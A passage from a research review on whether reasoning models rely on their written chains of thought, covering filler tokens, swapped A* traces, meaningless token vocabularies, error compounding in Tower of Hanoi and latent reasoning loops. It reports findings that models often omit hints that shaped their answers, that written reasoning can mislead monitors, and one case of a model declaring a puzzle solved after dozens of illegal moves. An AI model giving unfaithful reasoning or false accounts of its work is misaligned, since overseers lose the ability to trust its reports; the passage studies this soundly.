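Researchers who doubt that reasoning models depend on their chains of thought often cite experiments that add a hint about the answer to the question. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that Jia and Mu cite, models whose answers relied on such hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time. This shows that the chains of thought omitted an influence on the answer, but the models may still have depended on the steps they did write.

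Suppose a mathematics question comes with a hint that the answer is 12, and the model writes a calculation that ends in 12 without mentioning the hint. The model may have taken the answer directly from the hint and added the calculation for appearance. Or it may have used the hint to choose a formula that gives 12, then computed the answer from the numbers it wrote. The written reasoning omits the hint in both cases, but the answer depends on the calculation only in the second. To find out which happened, we could change a number in the calculation and see whether the answer changes.

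Conversely, on an easy problem, a model may compute 9 inside its layers by exactly the steps it writes down, without reading those steps back. The text would then describe the computation accurately and completely, but the model wouldn't be using it as memory. Jia and Mu accept that their experiments can't detect this, because they measure whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the network. An unused chain can mislead someone monitoring the model even if it is usually accurate, since an error in the text may have had no effect on the answer, and the model may have taken a shortcut that a flawless text doesn't show.

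## Does it matter what the tokens say?

Tokens can serve as working memory without making sense to a reader, but they do have to depend on the problem. However, some models answer more accurately after a row of dots, and some do better after training on steps written for a different problem. In both cases the text apparently stores no intermediate results, so the improvement must come from something other than iteration through the text.

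### What a row of dots can do

Filler tokens carry no information about the problem but give the model more positions to compute in. Wei and colleagues (2022) tried dots as a control, and Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced chains of thought with periods, but neither change helped these early language models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that a small transformer can learn to use filler tokens.

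In one of their tasks, called 3SUM, the model reads a list of items, each made up of a few digits. It must say whether any three items add up to zero in every digit, where sums wrap around at 10. One way to solve this is to add up every pair and look for a third item that cancels the sum:

```
items     A = 01    B = 10    C = 73    D = 27

pair      sum       item needed
A + B     11        99
A + C     74        36
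A + D     28        82
B + C     83        27  (D)
B + D     37        73  (C)
C + D     90        10  (B)
```

The last three rows all find the same triple. No row depends on another's result, so a network can compute all the rows at once, using one dot for each. In one layer, each dot's position reads two items and adds them. In the next layer, it searches the list for a third item that cancels the sum. The answer position then checks whether any of the dot positions found one.

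Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million weights on lists of twelve three-digit items. It got every answer right with dots but only 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. To check that the dots' positions held useful results, they froze a trained model except for its last attention layer, which they retrained with fewer dots. The model was still 98% accurate with about 60% of the dots, and got steadily worse with fewer. This fits the method above, because the model originally had about twice as many dots as pairs.

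In the other task, the model counts the pairs that cancel out. A random offset disguises every digit, and only the last token of the question identifies the offsets, so the model can't do the sums while it reads the list. The filler repeated the disguised list, with dots in between. In the best of five runs, accuracy was 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

The dots only worked with the right training. Half of the 3SUM training examples had dots, and the other half had the sums of the pairs written out. A model trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of fourteen, no better than a model without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried mixing the dots with a more natural chain of thought, in which a triple's second digits are checked only if its first digits cancel. In eight of nine runs, this training didn't help the model use the dots, and the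 ninth model barely used them. Each step in such a chain depends on an earlier result, so dots processed in parallel can't reproduce it.

### More positions, but no more depth

The software knows the dots in advance, so it can run the whole row through the network together with the question. Unlike a written result, a dot brings nothing back to layer 1, because it is the same dot whatever the network has worked out. We can compare the two using the crude 30-layer network from earlier, which does one step of a calculation per layer:

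```
after the question                     positions    longest chain of steps
answer at once                                 1                        30
1,000 dots, then the answer                1,001                        30
1,000 written results, then the answer     1,001                    30,030
```

This network can't do a calculation of 100 dependent steps with any number of dots. A model that generates its own dots has repeated application but no serial dependence, because no dot tells the next pass anything about the problem. (If the model could choose how many dots to write, the number might carry a little information, but in these experiments the researchers fixed it.)

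Pfau and colleagues express the same limit in terms of complexity classes. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens widens the circuit but keeps its depth constant, so the transformer stays inside TC0. Unless TC0 equals NC1, these tokens won't let it track the five cups through arbitrarily long lists.

Pfau and colleagues expect filler tokens to help within TC0, on problems that ask whether some combination of items exists. A question of the form "are there three items such that..." has three nested quantifiers, one for each item. With k quantifiers and n items, a transformer can use n^k dots as filler, one for each combination. Three quantifiers and 100 items would take a million dots, although 3SUM needs only about n² because attention can search for the third item by itself. Nobody has proved that transformers without filler can't solve such problems. One estimate that Pfau and colleagues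 cite suggests that even a small transformer could in principle handle 3SUM lists of up to 10,000 items, a figure they consider unrealistic. Their own model without filler may have failed on lists of twelve items because it couldn't learn the solution, rather than because no solution existed.

Researchers have also trained models with special "pause" tokens. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones et al., 2025) describes pauses as a way to widen a network's computation, whereas repeating its layers deepens the computation but prevents the work from being done in parallel. By the paper's account, the first large experiments with pause tokens found consistent benefits only when the tokens were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

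Galashov and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning alone. They put three pauses after every token of ordinary text and let the model output "don't know" until it was ready to predict the next token. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.67 without pauses, 10.36 with ordinary pauses and 10.13 with the "don't know" option. The software inserts all three pauses regardless, so the "don't know" outputs only determine which prediction counts and add no dependent steps.

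### Filler in large models

Some large models now benefit from filler without any training for it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models with about 60 layers each, by inserting filler between the question and the answer. One task asked for sums of two facts, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots, and Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on). DeepSeek's net gain was small, but many of its answers changed. With counting filler, 135 of its 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, so many others must have gone from right to wrong.

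A model can look up two facts in parallel, so it makes sense that extra positions would help. But DeepSeek gained far more on a task that looks serial, where filler raised its accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0%. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model has to go from 51 to 102, then to 81, 243 and 164, and each number depends on the one before.

This doesn't mean that filler added depth. Four operations should fit easily into 60 layers, and the model already solved almost a third of these problems without filler. To locate the computation, Brauer and colleagues applied the network's last step, which converts a vector into a guess at a token, to the internal vectors at every layer and position. Without filler, the numbers appeared in order at the answer position, with the earlier ones in lower layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were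 spread across the dots' positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each number appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. So the computation over the dots looked like a single ordinary pass with more positions. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

The vectors at the dots affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested this on another task, which adds a given number to one fact. They paired problems that had the same number but different facts, then copied the cache entries for 100 dots from the first problem's run into the second's. The first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both runs, so the information must have traveled through the cache.

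It isn't clear why this extra room should help with four dependent steps. It might give the network several opportunities to compute each step, or it might make the numbers easier to keep separate.

Baherwani and colleagues, whose tests of models without reasoning tokens came up in the previous section, tried counting from 1 to 100 before the answer in 13 models. The results varied a lot:

```
                      nested arithmetic        4-digit multiplication
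                      no filler    filler      no filler    filler
Claude Opus 4.5         45.8%      57.0%         71.8%      81.8%
Gemini 3 Flash          51.0%      61.7%         96.0%      97.0%
DeepSeek V3.2           34.5%      32.7%         70.6%      77.9%
GLM-5                   11.9%      13.4%         42.2%      39.2%
```

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the nested arithmetic. However, the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves through its API, and they warn that its results may reflect which responses they could count.

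Some of these effects don't come from work on the problem. Lists of words reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, and the model also stopped answering in the short format it had been using. In one multiplication test, filler helped Qwen3-235B even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything that came before them. Those positions therefore couldn't have computed anything from the question. The filler may only have changed how later positions divided their attention. A gain from filler is not enough to show even parallel computation on the problem.

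Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 write its own filler before solving equations. It solved 28.7% of them without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. Counting is an unusual filler because it is itself a loop, in which the model uses each number to produce the next, but this loop doesn't operate on the equations.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The other finding is about text that looks like reasoning but doesn't fit the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch to find a route through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each route, the training text contained a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it could explore next. For each one, it adds the number of steps taken to get there to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it explores the cell with the lowest total.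 If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), a trace might begin:

```
create  1 3   c0 c3
close   1 3   c0 c3
create  1 4   c1 c2
create  2 3   c1 c2
```

"Create" adds a cell to the list, and "close" marks it as explored. The last two numbers are the steps taken and the estimate. The trace contains the state the search needs, and a program can check every line.

Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces, so that each maze in the training data came with a search of some unrelated maze, followed by the correct route for the original one. If the traces help because the model learns to carry out the search, this should ruin its performance. The table shows how often the models found a legal route, which didn't have to be the shortest:

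```
trained on         tested on          no traces    correct traces    swapped traces
loop-free mazes    loop-free mazes      10.0%          79.9%             83.3%
loop-free mazes    caves                 0.1%           0.0%             11.7%
random walls       random walls           –             56.2%             89.1%
random walls       caves                  –             62.1%             95.4%
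```

When the model in the first row trained on correct traces, 97.7% of its correct routes came after a completely valid trace. For the models trained on swapped traces, the figure was 0%.

In training, the swapped traces had no connection with the mazes they followed, so the best way for a model to predict a trace was to ignore the maze and write a typical search. A trace written this way can't contain intermediate results for the current maze, and the gain from 10% to 83% therefore needs another explanation.

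One possibility is that the trace works as filler. The traces in one of the training sets were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, which gives the network many extra positions. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding paths, described earlier, also uses filler, though it needs far more. Another possibility is that the traces help only during training. Every trace follows rules about neighboring cells and distances that apply to all mazes, and a model that learns to predict thousands of such tokens may learn useful things about mazes in general. To tell these explanations apart, we could delete a trained model's trace or give the model the same trace for every maze. If it did well without any trace, the benefit came from training. If it needed a trace but any trace would do, the trace was acting as filler.

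The model also writes the route as text, one move at a time, and each move can depend on the moves before it, so a model with a useless trace could still be iterating while it writes its answer. But the model without traces could do this too, and it found only 10% of the routes.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the traces, in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes. As they swapped more, validity fell steadily, while accuracy fell at first and then recovered to match or exceed the normal model's. They conclude that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. But the dip in accuracy suggests that content matters to a model trained mostly on correct traces, since otherwise swapping a few should do no harm. Perhaps a model learns to rely on its traces when they are usually correct and to do without them when they never are, and performs worst when it can't tell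 correct traces from incorrect ones.

Models trained only on correct traces sometimes found the right route after an invalid trace. In one test, 12% of the correct routes on mazes like those in training followed an invalid trace, as did 48% of those on the hardest mazes. However, a single illegal line makes the whole trace invalid. For example, a trace that closes the same cell twice breaks the rules of A*, but every distance in it could still be right and useful to the model.

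Reinforcement learning weakened the connection between valid traces and correct routes. One model, trained on random walls with correct traces, improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on swapped traces of loop-free mazes improved from 83.3% to 99.5% and still produced no valid traces. These results are harder to interpret than the earlier ones because reinforcement learning favors any trace that makes a correct route more likely. The tokens could therefore come to depend on the maze in a way other than A*, and the checker would reject such a trace even if it helped the model find a correct route.

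### Should we call them thoughts?

Several of the same researchers use results like these to argue that people should stop calling intermediate tokens thoughts or reasoning traces (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). They say these names rest on little evidence and make people trust wrong answers, citing a study in which people were more likely to accept an incorrect answer when they also saw the model's trace. They also note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained the model to write readable English.

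They accept that the tokens improve accuracy, and they don't object to research on how the tokens help the model. They deny only that a user can rely on the tokens to understand how the model reached its answer, and that the tokens lead to the answer by any logic a reader could follow. Their position doesn't rule out serial dependence.

Their discussion of DeepSeek's "aha moment" bears more directly on iteration. They argue that a person who says "aha" has had some change of mind, but the model has no such internal state, and its next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token of input. This is a fair objection to treating "aha" as evidence that the model changed its mind. But one more token can determine what a computation does next, as in the parity chain, where the latest token is the entire state.

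Large models may have picked up multistep reasoning from human writing, so we may learn little about them from a small transformer trained only on mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues have some evidence that the results carry over. In their question-answering experiments, Llama and Qwen models trained on wrong steps with right answers outperformed models trained on correct steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mazes, and the results were largely consistent with those of the small models.

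However, all these experiments change a model's training data. They show that a model can improve at a task without learning correct steps, but they don't show that models generally ignore the steps they write. The editing experiments in the previous section are a better test of that, and pretrained models often followed the altered step.

As an alternative to calling the tokens thoughts, Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively suggest "prompt augmentations", meaning any added text that makes a correct answer more likely:

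```
P(correct | question + added text)  >  P(correct | question)
```

They point out that such text doesn't need to be readable, since apparent nonsense can also change what a model does. But the definition is too broad to help with the question of iteration. Nye and colleagues' scratchpad satisfies it because the carries make the right sum more likely, and a row of dots also satisfies it if the dots make the right answer more likely. Text can satisfy the inequality whether or not later passes use results from earlier ones.

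### A vocabulary with no meaning

Tokens can apparently carry information for the model even when they mean nothing to a reader. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave language models 64 new, initially meaningless tokens and trained the models to write sequences of up to 128 of them before answering.

In the first phase of training, the model read a question, a worked solution in words and a string of the new tokens, then learned to produce the answer. Ramji and colleagues blocked the answer from attending to the worked solution, so anything useful in the solution had to reach the answer through the vectors at the new tokens. In the second phase, they removed the worked solution and trained the model to write the new tokens from the question alone. They repeated both phases three times, then trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

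On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B reached 90.8% this way and generated an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. The same model with ordinary written reasoning reached 92.6% after comparable training, but used 1,671 tokens. A version with 128 identical pause tokens managed only 78.6%, below the 82.4% that the model scored before any of this training. (The pause version didn't get the same training, so the difference isn't due only to the tokens.)

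Results on the 2025 AIME are less clear. The model scored 24.4% with the new tokens and 25.6% with written reasoning. But in the new-token condition it generated 3,438 tokens per problem, and at most 128 of them could be from the new vocabulary. The rest were in the response itself, so the model may still have done most of its reasoning in words.

Unlike dots, these tokens can carry results back to layer 1. Each token is chosen from 64 options, so it conveys up to 6 bits, and 128 tokens convey up to 768 bits. The real figure is probably lower because the model came to use one token much more than the others.

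Ramji and colleagues found that shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, below the 85.8% of a model trained on answers without any reasoning. Cutting the string off after 32 tokens reduced accuracy to 84.6%. Shuffling a row of identical dots would change nothing, so the model must be using some information about which tokens it wrote and where. But these results don't show that the tokens build on earlier ones. Each token might record a separate fact about the question, in a format the model can use only if the order is right. Changing one early token and letting the model write the rest would help to settle this.

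## How long can the process run, and does it correct its own errors?

Reasoning models can carry out hundreds or thousands of steps in one run, but small errors build up and the models' own checking doesn't reliably catch them. One system has completed a million steps without a mistake, but it relied on software outside the model to store the state and compare several answers at every step.

### How errors multiply

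Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happens at the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the answer. It then gets all n steps right with probability p^n. With 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to a chosen level. For a level of 50%, it gives:

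```
accuracy per step        99%    99.9%    99.99%
length of task            69      693     6,931
```

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps.

Corrective feedback, the fourth sense of iteration, has a similar effect. If the model repairs 90% of its errors before the next step uses them, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. But if the same checks also turn 1% of correct steps into wrong ones, the success rate drops to 33%, which is worse than with no checking.

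Errors in real chains are not independent, and how they are distributed can matter more than the average accuracy. Suppose again that a model gets 99% of steps right over many chains of 100 steps. If the errors all fall on the same step in every chain, no chain succeeds. If they all fall in one chain out of every hundred, which gets every step wrong, 99% of chains succeed.

### The puzzle collapse

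*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that long chains break down. It tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n of each color. The other two puzzles are River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

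Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. The models without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but reasoning helped on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, all the models failed every time. The reasoning models generated more text as the puzzles grew, but began to generate less near the size at which they always failed, even though they were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

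The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. A model that could reliably repeat a stated procedure should have solved larger puzzles.

The chance of an error on each move seems to depend on the size of the puzzle. With eight disks, Claude typically made its first wrong move around move 40 of 255. At the same error rate, it would have failed about half of its attempts at the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but it solved that puzzle almost every time. Its first mistake also came earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100).

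### What the critics said

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for solutions with up to 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short before running out of space. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave an incomplete but correct list of moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the lists contained illegal moves long before the end.

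Lawsen correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original paper counted every attempt at these cases as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The revised paper drops these cases, but the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

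Other objections concern tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although there were few trials. This is good evidence that the models know the method. But the interpreter produces all 32,767 moves, so the loop runs outside the model. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves, which writing a program can't show.

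*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) adds that compounding error alone could make long solutions fail. A model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi only 44% of the time, but it would solve eight disks 97% of the time. Random sampling of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles with sampling and none when Shojaee and colleagues switched it off.

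Models from late 2025 and 2026 do better on some of these puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle, and that the number of reasoning tokens it uses grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The paper concludes that the model works through the plan serially, but the evidence is suggestive at best because it consists of token counts and summaries of the model's reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It still reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of the disks.

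### Errors that lead to more errors

The error rate may rise partly because models imitate their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −28. The list stayed in the context, so the model didn't have to plan or remember anything except the total.

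Without reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. By turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on. Earlier errors in the total can't explain this decline, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

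To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Some models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history had no errors, so the length of the text by itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. Errors lowered the accuracy even of models with over 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors have this effect because models are trained to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes will probably continue with more of them.

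Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have ignored the earlier errors rather than corrected them, since the software had removed the reasoning from earlier turns and the new reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers. Removing the old turns also helped models without reasoning, whereas prompting them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

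Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. But the researchers acknowledge that a model could add several groups of numbers in parallel, so each addition didn't necessarily depend on the one before.

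### Noise that builds up

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers another explanation of the collapse that doesn't require the model to have made earlier mistakes. In a repetitive task, attention should pick out the few tokens that matter at each step, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up over the text, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. The errors at different steps are correlated because the same slightly imprecise weights process similar tokens each time. Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula for independent errors fits their data poorly.

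Their own formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q that says, roughly, how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to the following, where n is the length of the task:

```
accuracy = 1 - e^( -1 / (r × n²) )
```

We can compare this with independent errors by choosing r so that both give 37% at 100 steps:

```
length of task           25     50    100    200    400
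independent errors      78%    61%    37%    13%     2%
accumulating noise     >99%    84%    37%    11%     3%
```

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays close to 100% for longer and then falls more steeply. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, although the model works the same way at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One task was a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied and the disks' labels scrambled, so that the models couldn't reproduce a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed here too, along the predicted curve. These results are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its cause, because formulas with adjustable parameters are easier to fit and a different assumption about how errors accumulate worked about as well. But another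 experiment does support the idea that attention causes the errors. When prompted to label each digit of a multiplication with its place, Flash became more accurate than the stronger Pro model with an ordinary prompt.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it worked when the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it isn't repeating one procedure even for addition.

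On their account, writing a token also corrects small errors by removing noise. If the network's final vector is slightly off but still closest to the right token, the model writes exactly that token, and the next pass reads it without the noise. But if the noise is large enough to make a wrong token the closest, the model writes the wrong token just as definitely.

### A million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move was made in a fresh call to the model. The prompt contained the strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move, and the model wrote the next move and the new positions. Outside code then passed those positions to the next call.

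The code also asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were much more often wrong. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the only competition is one wrong answer, the correct answer gets k votes ahead first with this probability:

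```
1 / (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)
```

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, about the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short answers, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The system made no errors, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

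This loop stores a state and repeats one rule, with each step depending on the last, but code runs the loop and the model only supplies the update. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply a rule very reliably one step at a time, but it gives little evidence of how long the model could continue in its own text. The error rate for single moves hardly changed as the number of disks grew, unlike in the long runs that Shojaee and colleagues studied. The models were different, but the contrast suggests that the difficulty came from the length of the run rather than the size of the puzzle.

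Voting keeps most errors out of the state but can't repair one that gets in, because each call receives only the current position and the last move. It also fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this happens in Checker Jumping. Most moves were easy, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time once the puzzle was large enough, so more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. The models usually failed by miscounting a long row of identical checkers. o4-mini tended to leave out a red one, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

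GPT-5.2 did better on such a move if it had a running start. The table shows its accuracy on the hardest move of a puzzle with 15 checkers of each color, depending on where it started writing:

```
starts at the hardest move      50%
starts one move earlier         74%
starts two moves earlier       100%
```

The text therefore helps, but apparently not by letting the model fix mistakes. When GPT-5.2 started at the hardest move and wrote eight moves, its accuracy was 50% on each. Runs that began correctly stayed correct, and the others don't seem to have recovered from their initial error.

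Pushkin and Abbé's system, LEAD, uses this. When the answers for a single move disagree, it has the model write runs of eight moves from the current position and from the one before. It discards runs that contradict moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, whereas generating each move in isolation failed beyond 11 of each color. Each 195-move solution took about 7 million tokens. As in the million-step experiment, outside code organized the checking.

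### Does the model fix its own mistakes?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Training for later reasoning models rewards reaching the right answer, so it encourages them more strongly to revise what they write.

Reasoning models sometimes go from a wrong answer to a right one. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while reasoning about puzzles and checked each one with a simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early, then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it mostly tried wrong solutions first and reached a correct one late. On the largest, it never found a correct solution and often kept returning to an early wrong one. In the Tower of Hanoi, later attempts were only slightly more accurate than earlier ones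 with five to seven disks, and almost none were correct with eight or more. These results show where correct solutions appear in the reasoning, but not whether the model corrected its errors, because a new attempt can succeed without the model having found the error in the old one.

Jia and Mu's experiments with planted errors, described earlier, test self-correction more directly. On two of the three benchmarks, the planted errors misled the reasoning model least often. But this result may overstate how well models correct themselves, because the researchers inserted errors that the model wasn't inclined to make. When a model gets the same move wrong more than half the time, as in Checker Jumping, rechecking the move will often repeat the mistake.

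Written signs of doubt are also a poor guide to how often models correct themselves. In an example from *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working on a variant of the Tower of Hanoi proposes a reading of the problem, writes "Wait", and then proposes the same reading in almost the same words. A model can also make errors without expressing any doubt. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B without reasoning made its first illegal move at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, made another 40 illegal moves, and then wrote that all the disks had arrived.

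Outside signals, such as the results of running code, can greatly help a model correct its errors. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini without tools sometimes answered that solvable River Crossing puzzles were impossible. When it could run code, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that held four. Its first plan failed in its own simulation, so it switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also had tools but didn't detect that its plan was wrong. These are individual cases, so they don't establish a rate, but they suggest that a model needs both a reliable signal and the ability to act on it.

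### Tasks that take people hours

METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that this horizon was doubling every seven months. On METR's May 2026 chart, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

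Models can do skilled work that would take a person a day or two, yet they lose track of the moves in Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. One reason is that the tests treat mistakes differently. A single illegal move in the puzzle ruins the whole solution, whereas a programmer can fix a bug an hour after writing it. The models in METR's tests can also use tools to run a program, read the error message and try again, so their long time horizons depend partly on corrections prompted by outside signals. These horizons can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps, because two tasks that take a person equally long may need very different numbers of dependent steps.

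## How does repetition through text compare with repetition inside the network?

Writing out steps as text gives a model a memory that grows as it works, and people can read and edit those steps. Loops inside the network can pass far more information from one round to the next, but running them longer doesn't by itself add memory. In the trained models researchers have tested, hidden steps also formed less of a chain than written ones.

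### Two loops that skip the text

Latent reasoning is repeated computation on a network's internal vectors, with no token written between rounds. One design for it is the looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion weights, called Huginn. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers:

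```
e     =  opening layers(text)
s(0)  =  random numbers
s(i)  =  block(e, s(i-1))            for rounds i = 1, 2, ..., r
next token  =  closing layers(s(r))
```

Huginn has only eight layers, but with 32 rounds, the computation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Huginn did better on reasoning benchmarks with more rounds, and it kept improving up to a higher number of rounds on GSM8K's word problems than on an easier science test.

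Repetition inside the network is closer to a programmer's loop than text generation is, because the network overwrites one state and uses the same block each time. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the round number as an input, but those models couldn't extrapolate. That fits the idea that the working version learned a rule that doesn't depend on the round number, as in a program's loop.

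*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents the other design, continuous chain of thought, or Coconut. Coconut feeds the last layer's vector directly into layer 1 on the next pass instead of turning it into a token. Each vector takes up a new position that later passes can read, so Coconut's memory grows with every step, as it does with text. Huginn's rounds, by contrast, reuse the same positions.

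Hao and colleagues began by training GPT-2 on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with a vector, then the first two steps, and so on. The training scored only the text that remained, so the vectors had to help predict what came next but didn't have to encode the deleted words. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, list the original scores and got nearly the same ones when they repeated the experiments:

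```
                                  written steps    continuous thoughts
GSM8K (word problems)                 42.9%               34.1%
ProntoQA (logic)                      98.8%               99.8%
ProsQA (logic that needs search)      77.5%               97.0%
```

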